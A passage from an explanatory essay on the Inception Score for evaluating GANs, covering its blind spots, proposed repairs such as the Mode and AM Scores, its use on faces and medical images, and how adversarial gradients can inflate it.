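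The formula needs only a list of class probabilities, so researchers could easily adapt it to sound and video by replacing the classifier. To score WaveGAN, a 2018 audio generator, they used a network that recognises spoken digits, much like the ten-class scoring that Gallo Fernández describes. For their 2017 video generator, temporal GAN, Saito, Matsumoto and Saito used C3D, which classifies short clips by the action they show.

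### Was the progress real?

Lucic and colleagues doubted that the many new GANs showed much progress in training methods. They compared seven GANs that differed mainly in their loss functions, using the same network design for nearly all of them. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each method on each of four datasets, then retrained the best combination 50 times from different starting weights. The study would have taken nearly seven years on a single graphics processor.

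They measured the results with FID, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP averaged 55.8 and the standard loss from 2014 averaged 58.5, a small gap for a method that had recently set a record. The gaps were larger on other datasets but didn't consistently favor WGAN-GP. It was the best of the seven on celebrity faces, at 30.0 compared with 55.0 for the 2014 loss, but the worst on MNIST digits, at 20.3 compared with 6.8.

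Lucic and colleagues conclude that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that no method consistently beats the 2014 loss. The second claim is better supported than the first, because scores that differ by 25 points on faces are hard to call similar. They also found that a worse method could beat a better one if it was tuned much more. A record score is therefore weak evidence of a method's quality unless the paper also reports how many attempts it took.

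The study didn't use the Inception Score, so it doesn't directly show that records in that metric were meaningless. But those records have the weaknesses it identified, as progressive growing's lucky run and WGAN-GP's search for a better network show. Barratt and Sharma write that the study's result didn't surprise them, given their own doubts about the metric.

The doubt is mostly about why the images got better, and much less about whether they did. Lucic and colleagues warn that they tested only one small network design and that larger ones could improve every model. BigGAN confirmed this a year later, when bigger batches and wider layers raised the score more than most new loss functions had.

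Having a popular metric also did not settle which methods worked. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) still blamed the "plethora" of competing losses, normalisation schemes and network designs on the lack of a way to quantify GANs' failures. *StudioGAN* (2022) rebuilt 30 existing GANs in one software library so that researchers could train and score them under the same conditions instead of copying numbers from one another's tables.

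## What kinds of variety does the score miss?

A generator that can draw only *K* pictures, one for each of the classifier's classes, can get the maximum score of *K*. It does so if it returns the pictures equally often and each is so clear that the classifier gives its class a probability of 1. Each image's label distribution then has zero entropy and the marginal distribution is uniform, which are the two conditions for the maximum. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a generator limited to one whippet, one school bus and one picture for each of the other 998 classes would score 1,000, and a generator with a million different pictures couldn't score more.

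Lesort, Stoian and colleagues (2018), in *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones*, raise this objection, and *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) makes the general point that the score measures diversity between classes but not within them. Mutual information shows why. It is symmetric, so for a generator with a finite stock of pictures the log score, *H(y)* − *H(y|x)*, also equals

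$$\log\mathrm{IS} = H(x) - H(x\mid y)$$

Here *H(x)* measures the variety of all the pictures, and *H(x|y)* measures the variety that remains once the label is known. If each of the *K* classes has *m* pictures, all equally likely, and the classifier is certain about every one, then *H(x)* is log(*Km*) and *H(x|y)* is log *m*. The difference is log *K* for any *m*, because increasing *m* raises both terms by the same amount.

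Losing within-class variety can even raise the score. In the earlier example with four classes, suppose the classifier gives half the pictures in each class 97% for their main class and the other half 78%. If the generator stops drawing the 78% pictures and repeats the others, the score rises from 2.50 to 3.38.

Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*. They measured how alike the images within each CIFAR-10 class were, using multi-scale structural similarity, which compares two images at several resolutions and is higher for similar images. One variant of AC-GAN had an average similarity of 0.61 in its worst class, which indicates obvious collapse, but it had a higher Inception Score than a plain GAN (7.41 versus 7.04). Cutting the weight of its classification loss to a tenth lowered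 the similarity to 0.35, with no obvious collapse, but also lowered the Inception Score to 7.19.

The change also weakened the pressure to draw recognisable objects, which may be why the score fell. Either way, the version with the collapse had the higher Inception Score.

The score measures variety across the classifier's classes rather than the dataset's. ImageNet divides dogs into breeds, so a CIFAR-10 generator can score lower if all its dogs are whippets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why an ImageNet classifier works reasonably well for CIFAR-10. It probably also explains why the score got worse when Xu and colleagues replaced real photographs with the central image of their cluster. The score can fall if the classifier gave the lost images different label distributions, regardless of their labels in the dataset.

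### Memorised training images

The formula uses only the class probabilities assigned to each image. A generator that stores the training photographs and returns them at random therefore gets the same score as the training set, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10 that score is 11.24, well above BigGAN's 9.22, although such a generator produces no new images.

On ImageNet, a generator that copies the classifier's training photographs can outscore one that produces entirely new images as good and as varied as real photographs. At 128 by 128 pixels, the copies would score 233, while the new images would probably score close to 166, the score of the validation photographs.

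A generator could score even higher by storing only the photographs that the classifier labels most confidently. Barratt and Sharma make this point about memorising "an appropriate subset" of the training data, and ask researchers to report a second measure that would reveal copying. One common check is to print generated images beside the most similar training images. *DeLiGAN* (Gurumurthy, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu, 2017) does this for a few samples, using the distance between pixel values. The check can expose exact copies, but it may miss a copy shifted sideways by a few pixels, because the shift can make the pixel values very different from the original's.

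### Why the real distribution doesn't get the best score

A perfect classifier wouldn't solve the problem. Barratt and Sharma show this with an example in which each "image" is a single number, drawn equally often from two classes. Numbers in class 0 follow a normal distribution centred on −1, and numbers in class 1 follow one centred on 1. If both distributions have a variance of 2, the classes overlap heavily.

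The best possible classifier applies Bayes' rule to the two bell curves, and most of the terms cancel:

$$p(y=1\mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/4}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/4}+e^{-(x+1)^2/4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At *x* = 0 the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. At *x* = 1, the centre of class 1, it gives that class only 73%, because class 0 often produces values near 1 too. At *x* = 10 it gives class 1 more than 99.99%.

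Every generator in the table below is symmetric around zero, so the marginal is 50% for each class and *H(y)* is log 2. The scores differ only because some generators produce more numbers near zero, where the classifier is unsure. Barratt and Sharma describe most of these cases but don't give scores, so the scores here come from numerical integration.

| What the generator outputs | Score (maximum 2) |
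|---|---|
| The true distribution | 1.22 |
| A normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 20 | 1.53 |
| Any number from −100 to 100, equally likely | 1.97 |
| −10 half the time and 10 half the time | 1.999 |

The true distribution gets the lowest score. The generator at the bottom of the table has only two outputs, both so far from zero that fewer than one real data point in a billion is as far away. The score approaches 2 as the two outputs move towards minus and plus infinity, which Barratt and Sharma identify as the optimum.

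The problem comes from the formula, since the classifier's probabilities are exactly right for the real data. The formula has no term for the real data, so it doesn't penalize outputs that never occur in them. Matching the data gives the maximum score only if the real classes are equally common and the classifier is certain about every real example. Photographs rarely meet the second condition, because a real collection includes dogs half hidden behind sofas and pictures with two objects. A generator that leaves these out can outscore one that reproduces them.

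### Uneven classes

The classes in real data often aren't equally common. Suppose a dataset is 90% cats, 5% dogs and 5% ships, and the classifier is certain about every picture. The real data score only 1.48 because the marginal class distribution is uneven. A generator that draws all three classes equally often scores 3.00. One that draws only dogs and ships, in equal numbers, misses nine-tenths of the data but scores 2.00, which is higher than the real data's score.

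For ImageNet, whose classes are also somewhat uneven, Barratt and Sharma recommend either training on a balanced subset or allowing for the imbalance in the calculation. Researchers have proposed two scores that use the training data's class distribution, but the first one fails.

### The Mode Score

Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted to measure how many modes their GANs missed. They rejected the Inception Score on the ground that a generator that collapsed to one very bad image could get a perfect score. This is a mistake, since such a generator scores 1, the minimum. (A 2023 survey, *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023), similarly warns that nearly identical samples inflate the score. They can do so only if they still cover many classes.)

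Their replacement, the Mode Score, is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,r(y)\bigr) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,r(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where *r(y)* is the distribution of labels in the training data and *p(y)* is, as before, the marginal for the generated images. The idea seems sensible. The first term compares each image with the training data's classes, and the second penalises a generator whose overall mix of classes differs from the training data's.

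But the training data have no effect on the result. Zhou and colleagues proved this by expanding both divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,r(y)\bigr) = -H(y\mid x) - \sum_k p(k)\log r(k)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,r(y)\bigr) = -H(y) - \sum_k p(k)\log r(k)$$

The sum containing *r* is the same in both lines because averaging *p(k|x)* over the images gives *p(k)*. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *H(y)* − *H(y|x)*, the log of the Inception Score.

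The proof uses the same formula that Che and colleagues published, with different symbols. Che and colleagues describe *r* as the distribution of labels in the training data, while Zhou and colleagues use the classifier's average prediction for the training images. This difference doesn't affect the proof, which works for any *r* that gives some probability to every class the generator uses.

Che and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST digits and used the Mode Score to compare GANs with and without their new training penalties across many settings. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) later followed their procedure. Both papers were in effect reporting Inception Scores from a digit classifier, so the Mode Score adds nothing to their comparisons. The comparisons can still be informative, especially since the ten digits are about equally common.

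### The AM Score

Zhou and colleagues proposed the AM Score, named after activation maximisation, to make the training data count. Their first version swapped the order of the distributions in both of the Mode Score's divergences. The divergence now runs from the training data's average to each image, so it becomes enormous whenever the classifier is nearly certain about an image. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* has a simpler formula:

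$$\mathrm{AM} = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(r(y)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr) + H(y\mid x)$$

Lower is better, and the minimum is zero. The first term is zero when the generator's class mix matches the training data's, and the second is zero when the classifier is certain about every image. For the dataset of cats, dogs and ships, the three scores are:

| Generator | Inception Score | Mode Score | AM Score (lower is better) |
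|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the data | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of each class | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| No cats | 2.00 | 2.00 | infinite |

The AM Score puts the generators in the right order. (With a real classifier the last value would be large but finite.)

Zhou and colleagues recommend using a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator. With their CIFAR-10 classifier, 99.6% of real training images had an entropy below 0.05 nats, so nearly all real images counted as equally clear. A GAN called LabelGAN beat an improved version of AC-GAN on Inception Score, 8.63 to 8.56, but lost on the new AM Score, where lower is better, 0.13 to 0.10.

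The AM Score corrects only for class balance. A generator that makes one clear picture per class, repeated in the training data's proportions, gets a perfect score of zero. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the class of each generated image in advance, their model's AM Score improved from 0.08 to 0.05 while its Inception Score fell from 8.83 to 8.35. They suspect that the AM Score improved because of slight collapse within classes. Their evidence, which they call "not very strict", is that the images changed less when the noise changed. The similarity measure was 0.36 in both settings, so it doesn't confirm their explanation.

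### Attempts to score variety within a class

The modified Inception Score of Gurumurthy and colleagues compares images that the classifier puts in the same class:

$$\text{m-IS} = \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_j}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x_i)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_j)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Both *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ come from the same class. Gurumurthy and colleagues compute the score for each class and average the results, and they treat higher values as better. If a class contains only copies of one picture, every divergence is zero and the score for that class is 1.

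A class of very different pictures also scores 1 if the classifier gives them identical lists of probabilities. The score rises when the lists differ, which can easily happen because some images are unclear. In the four-class example, a set of cat images that all get 97% for "cat" scores 1.00. Blurring half of them until they get 78% raises the score to 1.11.

Gurumurthy and colleagues designed the score to test DeLiGAN, a GAN for small and varied training sets. DeLiGAN learns the positions and widths of 50 to 100 Gaussians and draws its noise from their mixture, instead of from one simple distribution. After training on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, its score averaged 2.28 over the ten classes, compared with 2.15 for an ordinary GAN.

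Nearly all of that advantage comes from horses, where DeLiGAN scored 3.63 and the ordinary GAN 2.12. Over the other nine classes, their published scores average 2.13 and 2.09. DeLiGAN did worse on cats, dogs and trucks, scoring only 1.27 for dogs against the ordinary GAN's 2.22. There are no scores for real images, so readers can't tell whether DeLiGAN's overall score of 2.28 is close to that of real photographs, or whether its 3.63 for horses reflects variety rather than confusion. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that DeLiGAN's samples look more varied, but they didn't test the modified score against human ratings of variety.

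Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, interpret much the same quantity in the opposite way. They consider generators that draw a requested class *c*, and average the classifier's lists over all the images for that request to get *p(y|c)*. They then define a between-class score and a within-class score:

$$\mathrm{BCIS} = \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid c)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

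$$\mathrm{WCIS} = \exp\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid c}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid c)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The two multiply to give the ordinary score. To see this, split the logarithm in the original formula at *p(y|c)*:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)} = \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid c)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y)}$$

Averaging over labels, images and requests turns the right-hand side into log WCIS + log BCIS, so IS = BCIS × WCIS.

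Benny and colleagues want BCIS to be high and WCIS to be low. If a generator draws dogs and ships when asked for cats, the classifier's probabilities for those images vary a lot, and WCIS rises. Gurumurthy and colleagues would count similar variation as diversity, but they group images by the class the classifier predicts, which excludes most of the outright errors. The class probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether the variation is error or diversity.

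The split is very good at detecting generators that ignore the requested class. Benny and colleagues tested four GANs on CIFAR-10 with a classifier trained on its ten classes, and asked 20 people who knew the field to rate the images from 1 to 10.

| Images | IS | BCIS | WCIS | Human rating for matching the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 8.45 | 7.41 | 1.14 | |
| Conditional GAN | 7.10 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 7.0 |
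| AC-GAN | 7.01 | 6.36 | 1.10 | 8.0 |
| Semi-supervised GAN, modified | 6.84 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 2.5 |
| InfoGAN | 6.52 | 3.25 | 2.01 | 4.2 |

The Inception Scores of the conditional and semi-supervised GANs differ by less than 4%, but the semi-supervised GAN's BCIS is less than half as high. BCIS ranks the four models in the same order as human ratings of how well the images match the requested class. The Inception Score does match the order of the human ratings for quality and for diversity, which don't take the requested class into account.

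On MNIST, the Inception Score was much less informative about the size of the differences. People rated the semi-supervised GAN's diversity at 3.5 and the conditional GAN's at 8.8. The two models' Inception Scores were 8.87 and 9.87, and real digits scored 9.86. The semi-supervised GAN therefore scored 90% as high as real digits, even though raters saw a severe lack of variety in its images.

Neither BCIS nor WCIS measures within-class variety directly. One clear picture per class gives the best possible value of both. Benny and colleagues left the two scores out of their simulation of mode collapse because, like the original Inception Score, they can't detect it. A within-class FID, which compares generated and real images one class at a time, did react strongly. It also identified classes in which BigGAN had collapsed, such as digital clocks.

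Other proposals use real images directly instead of the two entropies. For datasets without suitable labels, Che and colleagues trained a separate discriminator on noisy images and used it to count the real test images that a generator seemed unable to produce. On celebrity faces, a plain GAN missed 5,463 images and their best model missed 74. Slightly more noise reduced these counts to 590 and 13, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much is missing.

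Lesort and colleagues trained a classifier on generated images and tested it on real ones. A generator that made only one picture per class would do badly, because the classifier would have only one example of each class to learn from. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the classifier trained on the best generator's images got 84.4% right, compared with 87.1% for one trained on real images. The test doesn't detect memorisation, since a generator that replayed its training set would match the 87.1%.

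### Did any of the repairs catch on?

None of the modified scores seems to have become standard, although nobody appears to have counted how many papers use them. *TinyGAN* (2020) acknowledges that a model can get a perfect Inception Score by generating one image per class, but still reports the score because it is "widely used in prior works". It also reports FID separately for each class to cover variety within classes. Benny and colleagues (2020) describe the ordinary Inception Score and FID as the most widely accepted metrics. *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* lists the modified score and the Mode Score as remedies, but doesn't mention that the Mode Score is identical to the original Inception Score.

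Researchers also had little reason to switch to the repaired versions of the score. The AM Score works best with a new classifier for each dataset, and the between-class and within-class scores require generators that take class labels. FID needs neither and can detect missing variety within classes, so researchers who wanted to cover that weakness could report FID beside the Inception Score.

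## Does the score work on images unlike ImageNet?

The Inception network assigns probabilities only to ImageNet categories. Salimans and colleagues nevertheless introduced the score on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are much broader, and later papers applied it to faces, bedrooms, birds and medical scans. On such images, the network may not make a confident prediction for a good picture, and its predictions for a varied set may not be spread evenly across categories.

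### What the network predicts for CIFAR-10

Barratt and Sharma ran real CIFAR-10 images through an Inception network. The ten categories it predicted most often were moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, threshing machine, hartebeest, amphibian, Japanese spaniel, fox squirrel and milk can. Barratt and Sharma call several of these obscure and confusing, and suggest that the marginal label distribution is far from correct.

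Some classes on the list fit CIFAR-10 better than their names suggest. The table describes sorrel as a garden herb, but the ImageNet category is a reddish-brown horse, and ImageNet's "amphibian" is an amphibious vehicle. Moving van, sorrel, container ship, airliner, hartebeest and Japanese spaniel are reasonable matches for CIFAR-10's trucks, horses, ships, airplanes, deer and dogs. Nothing in CIFAR-10 corresponds to a milk can or a fox squirrel. Birds and cats are missing from the list, probably because ImageNet divides them into so many species and breeds that no single one gets enough probability to appear.

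The network is also far less confident about CIFAR-10 images than about ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of *p(y|x)* for three kinds of image. The last column converts their figures into effective numbers of classes.

| Images | Average entropy | Effective classes per image |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 1.97 bits | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 4.66 bits | 25 |
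| Random pixels | 6.51 bits | 91 |

Measured by the entropy of the classifier's predictions, a real CIFAR-10 photograph is closer to random noise than to an ImageNet photograph. If low entropy indicates a clear image, most CIFAR-10 images would count as unclear.

### Why narrow categories raise the entropy

Barratt and Sharma attribute part of the uncertainty to ImageNet's narrow categories. A classifier may be sure that a picture shows a cat but unsure of the breed, and its doubt about the breed adds to the entropy:

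$$H(\text{breed}\mid x) = H(\text{animal}\mid x) + \sum_a p(a\mid x)\,H(\text{breed}\mid a,x)$$

Here *a* runs over the kinds of animal. ImageNet has five categories of domestic cat. If the network assigns all its probability to cats, with 20% on each category, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, already above the average for ImageNet photographs. An even split over the 120 dog breeds would give 6.91 bits, more than the average for random pixels, even though all the probability is on dogs.

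High entropy in the predictions for each image doesn't necessarily lower the score, though, because uncertainty about breeds also raises the entropy of the marginal. Suppose a generator draws cats and airliners equally often and the network never confuses the two. If every cat gets the same even split over five breeds, the breeds add ½ log 5 to both *H(y)* and *H(y|x)*, and the score is 2, the same as with a single cat category. If each cat clearly belongs to one breed and the generator draws all five equally often, the score is 2√5, or about 4.47. Splitting a category therefore can't lower the score, but can raise it when images differ in ways the narrower categories capture.

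Real CIFAR-10 images score 11.24 with the original network, which is close to the dataset's ten classes only by coincidence. With about 25 effective classes per image, a score of 10 or 11 means that the whole set covers roughly 250 to 285 effective ImageNet classes. If the network distinguished only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the score couldn't exceed 10, so part of it must come from differences between images of the same class.

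### The two entropies during training

The entropy of the marginal should rise as a generator learns to produce more kinds of objects. When Zhou and colleagues tracked it during CIFAR-10 training, it kept oscillating. They then used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to measure the mismatch between the mix of classes in the generated images and in the training data, and this mismatch fell steadily. In their second 2017 paper, they report that the entropy under the ImageNet classifier usually fell during training.

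A likely reason *H(y)* falls is that the classifier spreads its probabilities evenly across many classes for the shapeless images of early training, so the average is evenly spread too. As the images become clearer, the probabilities for each image concentrate on fewer classes, and the average can do the same even if the generator is drawing more kinds of object. A falling *H(y)* on CIFAR-10 therefore isn't good evidence of lost variety.

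The confidence term has a similar problem, because real images of some classes get much more confident predictions than others. Zhou and colleagues found that predictions had an average entropy of 2.14 for real trucks and 3.80 for real birds. In nats, these are the entropies of an even spread over about 8 and 45 classes. A generator that made perfect birds would therefore do worse on the confidence term than one that made perfect trucks.

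Zhou and colleagues conclude that, with the ImageNet classifier, the score mainly tracks diversity and that no reliable evidence shows it measures quality. To support the first claim, they simulated samples that each belonged to a different class and found that removing samples at random lowered the score. Because every sample had a probability of 1 for its own class, the simulation could show only that the score responds to missing classes, not how it responds to unclear images.

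### Damaged faces and damaged photographs

Two experiments with deliberately damaged images suggest how much the score's performance depends on what the images show. In five tests, Heusel and colleagues added random noise to faces from CelebA, blurred them, covered parts of them with black rectangles, swirled them, and turned random pixels black or white. In a sixth, they replaced some of the faces with ImageNet photographs. Each test had an undamaged version and three increasing levels of damage.

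FID, which compares generated images with real ones, got worse at every step. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved in the wrong direction. (Heusel and colleagues plot the score subtracted from its maximum, so where their caption describes a decrease, the score itself went up.)

Lee and Lee (2021), in *TREND*, a paper proposing another metric, damaged 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with noise, blur and random erasing. Their Inception Scores fell every time the damage increased:

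| Damage | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 189.5 | 145.7 | 106.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 139.5 | 54.0 | 22.0 |
| Random erasing | 66.3 | 11.3 | 3.1 |

The erasing ratios were 25%, 50% and 75%. Lee and Lee object that mild erasing (66.3) scored better than medium blur (54.0), which they consider inconsistent with human judgment. FID ranked the two in the opposite order. But Lee and Lee report no human ratings of the damaged images, and people might reasonably disagree about whether a blurred photograph is better than one with a quarter missing. The steady fall within each row is stronger evidence, because almost everyone would agree that more blur is worse.

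We can explain the difference between the two experiments by treating the score as a measure of information about ImageNet categories. An undamaged ImageNet photograph provides a lot of this information, and damage removes some of it. A face provides little to begin with because no category is for human faces, so the network presumably responds to hair, clothing or background instead. Random damage may make the network's predictions differ more from one face to the next, which would raise the score.

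The blur results also suggest another reason CIFAR-10 images get uncertain predictions. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 299 pixels across can't restore missing detail, so the network receives something like a heavily blurred photograph.

Generated faces score low even when they are excellent. Lee and Lee measured 4.7 for StyleGAN and 4.8 for StyleGAN2, two GANs that produce detailed portraits, while BigGAN scored 144.6 on ImageNet in its ordinary setting. Lee and Lee take this as a sign that the score is inadequate for other datasets. The low values alone don't prove that, because a varied set of real faces could also score low, and both GANs still scored well above a model that often makes blurry images (2.4). The more serious problem is that StyleGAN2's Inception Score was only 2% higher than StyleGAN's, even though its FID was about a third lower.

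The problem seems to come mostly from the class probabilities rather than from using an ImageNet network. In the bedroom experiment by Xu and colleagues, the Inception Score wrongly improved, while most of the other metrics correctly got worse. Those metrics used features from an earlier stage of the same network. Xu and colleagues argue that these features are much more general than the final probabilities.

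### Why ImageNet pictures improve a set of faces

The test in which Heusel and colleagues replaced faces with ImageNet photographs is a special case, because the formula predicts that the score should rise. In an extreme version, the network gives every face the same label with complete certainty, so a set containing only faces scores 1. The ImageNet photographs are all perfectly clear and cover the other 999 categories evenly. If they make up a share *s* of the set, the conditional entropy is still zero, and the log of the score is the entropy of the marginal:

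$$\log\mathrm{IS} = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s) + s\log 999$$

Replacing a quarter of the faces raises the score from 1 to 9.9, replacing half raises it to 63, and replacing three quarters raises it to 312. Real photographs would raise the score less because the network classifies them with less confidence.

The higher score correctly measures how well the images cover ImageNet's categories, but it's useless for someone trying to generate faces, because the generator that produces buses and whippets scores better than the one that produces faces.

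### Do CIFAR-10 rankings survive?

A metric can rank generators correctly even if some of its components are misleading. The best defence of the score on CIFAR-10 is that its rankings often matched visual impressions, as Salimans and colleagues judged and Stein and colleagues later found in a large human study.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the Inception Score was fairly consistent with their AM Score, which they computed with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their second paper compares six GANs in two training settings. In each setting, 14 of the 15 pairs of GANs have the same order under both metrics. This agreement is impressive because the metrics use different classifiers and formulas, although some of the gaps between GANs were large enough for almost any metric to detect.

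Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) by changing only the classifier. They trained four kinds of GAN with many settings and computed each run's Inception Score twice, once with the usual ImageNet network and once with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The second network misclassified 5.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

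α-GAN, the method the paper introduces, ranked first with the ImageNet network, while WGAN-GP ranked first with the CIFAR-10 network. In one set of runs, 15% were in the top half with the ImageNet network but in the bottom half with the CIFAR-10 network. This figure would be 0% if the rankings were identical and 25% if they were unrelated. Since the halves are equal in size, another 15% must have moved the opposite way, so 30% of the runs were in different halves in the two rankings. A correlation of about 0.6 would produce that much disagreement if both sets of scores followed bell curves.

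Rosca and colleagues conclude that using a classifier trained on another dataset can be misleading. The experiment had no human ratings to show which network's ranking was right. WGAN-GP also did better when evaluated by a separate critic, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones not used to train the generator. This is only weak support for the CIFAR-10 network's ranking, because the critic was of the same type that WGAN-GP trains against.

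The two studies are compatible. Scores from the ImageNet network can rank clearly different methods on CIFAR-10, but they're much less reliable for choosing among many similar runs, as researchers do when they tune a model.

### Retraining the classifier

Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for ImageNet generators. For other generators, they advise training the classifier on the generator's own dataset. This makes the categories relevant, but it requires labels and changes the scale. The CIFAR-10 network used by Rosca and colleagues has a maximum score of 10. Real test images scored 9.18 with that network and 11.25 with the ImageNet network.

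Text-to-image researchers adopted a version of this remedy early. *StackGAN* (2016) fine-tunes two Inception networks, which means it continues training them on new data. One is fine-tuned on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and the other on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The bird network is trained to distinguish one kind of sparrow from another, which matters when all the generated images are birds.

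Researchers have also retrained the classifier for faces. *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions* (2018) uses a network trained on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs labelled by person. The score is high if the network confidently matches each generated face to a person and the generated faces match many different people. But a realistic face that resembles nobody in VGGFace2 may not get a confident prediction.

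The main drawback is that scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, even for the same generator and dataset. *C4Synth* (2018) gives StackGAN's score on the bird dataset as 3.70. *Text-to-image Synthesis via Symmetrical Distillation Networks* (2018) gives it as 4.95 and links to the standard ImageNet network. The gap of 1.25 is almost as wide as the range in the *C4Synth* table, where the worst model scores 2.88 on birds and the best 4.15. With a score of 4.95, StackGAN would rank first in that table instead of fifth. The classifier may not explain the entire gap, since the papers could also have used different sets of generated images.

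Sharing the retrained network solves much of this problem. *Efficient Neural Architecture for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2020) uses the bird and flower networks provided with StackGAN, so its scores are on the same scale as those of other papers that use these networks. Sharing doesn't help laboratories working with a new kind of image, because no retrained network exists for it yet.

### Surgical images and medical scans

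Medical images are even less like ImageNet, but *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) reports that the Inception Score and related metrics "remain widely used" for assessing synthetic ones. In a typical example, *orGAN*, Nataraj, Sogabe and Kawashima (2025) generated images of bleeding organs to train software that locates bleeding during surgery. They trained the generators on photographs of silicone organs, which are easier to obtain than labelled surgical footage.

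Nataraj and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 in two phases and scored the surgical images from each version with the standard ImageNet network. StyleGAN2 scored 1.64 after the first phase and 2.22 after the second, and StyleGAN3 scored 2.21 and 2.24. They selected the second-phase StyleGAN3 for its score and visual stability. They warn that surgical images are outside the network's domain and that the scores "should be read relatively". Even in relative terms, the selected version scored only 1% higher than the second-phase StyleGAN2, and they report no spread. They still conclude that the scores are high and indicate fidelity and diversity.

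The paper's test on real surgery is much more informative than the Inception Score of 2.24, which couldn't have shown that the generated images were a valuable supplement to photographs for training bleeding detectors but nearly useless alone. Detectors trained on equal numbers of silicone-organ photographs and generated images were correct on 85.8% of frames in one video and 99.9% in another. Those trained only on the photographs were correct on 58.6% and 92.4%, and those trained only on generated images on 0.1% and 15.6%.

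*Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) calls the score exploratory and acknowledges that it wasn't designed for greyscale medical images. Yet the paper treats a plain GAN's low score as proof that the GAN can't produce high-quality scans.

In *Assessment of Conditional Diffusion Model for Synthetic Histopathology Image Generation*, Kahaki, Li and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration tested whether the score works better with a specialised network. They generated microscope images of stained tissue, and the better of their two kinds of model averaged 1.03 on the standard score, barely above the minimum of 1. The correlation between the score and how well a separate program could outline cell nuclei was 0.07 for the standard version and 0.61 for a version that used networks trained on tissue images.

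That difference is promising, but the published p-values imply only 16 data points. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap considerably, at about −0.44 to 0.55 for the standard score and 0.16 to 0.85 for the modified one. The modified score also uses normalised feature vectors instead of class probabilities, so readers can't interpret it as an effective number of classes.

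Training a network on medical images doesn't guarantee a better metric. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on evaluating synthetic radiology images, cites a study of 16 generators across four types of medical imaging. In that study, rankings based on ImageNet networks agreed with expert judgment better than rankings based on networks trained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. The study compared the networks as feature extractors, so it doesn't directly test an Inception Score that uses a classifier retrained on medical classes. But a laboratory that trains its own medical network still has to check the resulting scores against expert judgment.

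## What happens when the score itself is optimised?

Salimans and colleagues recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for generators "trained via some independent criterion". They warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier confidently assigns them to a class that people don't see in them. They based this prediction on earlier research into image classifiers and did not test it on the score.

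### Why the classifier's confidence is easy to raise

The Inception network was trained only on real photographs, and was penalised for classifying them wrongly or with low confidence. Its confidence about an image unlike any photograph is therefore a by-product of how it learned to separate real photographs into classes.

Anyone with a copy of the network can also calculate how to raise its confidence. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, which lists how much the probability of class *j* would change with a small increase in each value. Moving every value by a small amount *ε*, in whichever direction helps, gives

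$$p(j\mid x_{\text{new}}) \approx p(j\mid x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial p(j\mid x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $x_i$ is one colour value. Suppose the derivatives average only 0.001 in size and *ε* is also 0.001. No single value has a noticeable effect, but together they raise the probability by about 27 percentage points.

### From random pixels to a score of 986

Barratt and Sharma used this to build an image generator with a nearly perfect score:

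1. Pick a starting image and a target class.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's probability, and move every colour value by 0.001 in the direction that raises it.
3. Repeat step 2 for 100 steps and output the result.
4. Start again with a new image and the next of the 1,000 classes.

No colour value can move by more than 0.1 in total, a tenth of the full range if values run from 0 to 1.

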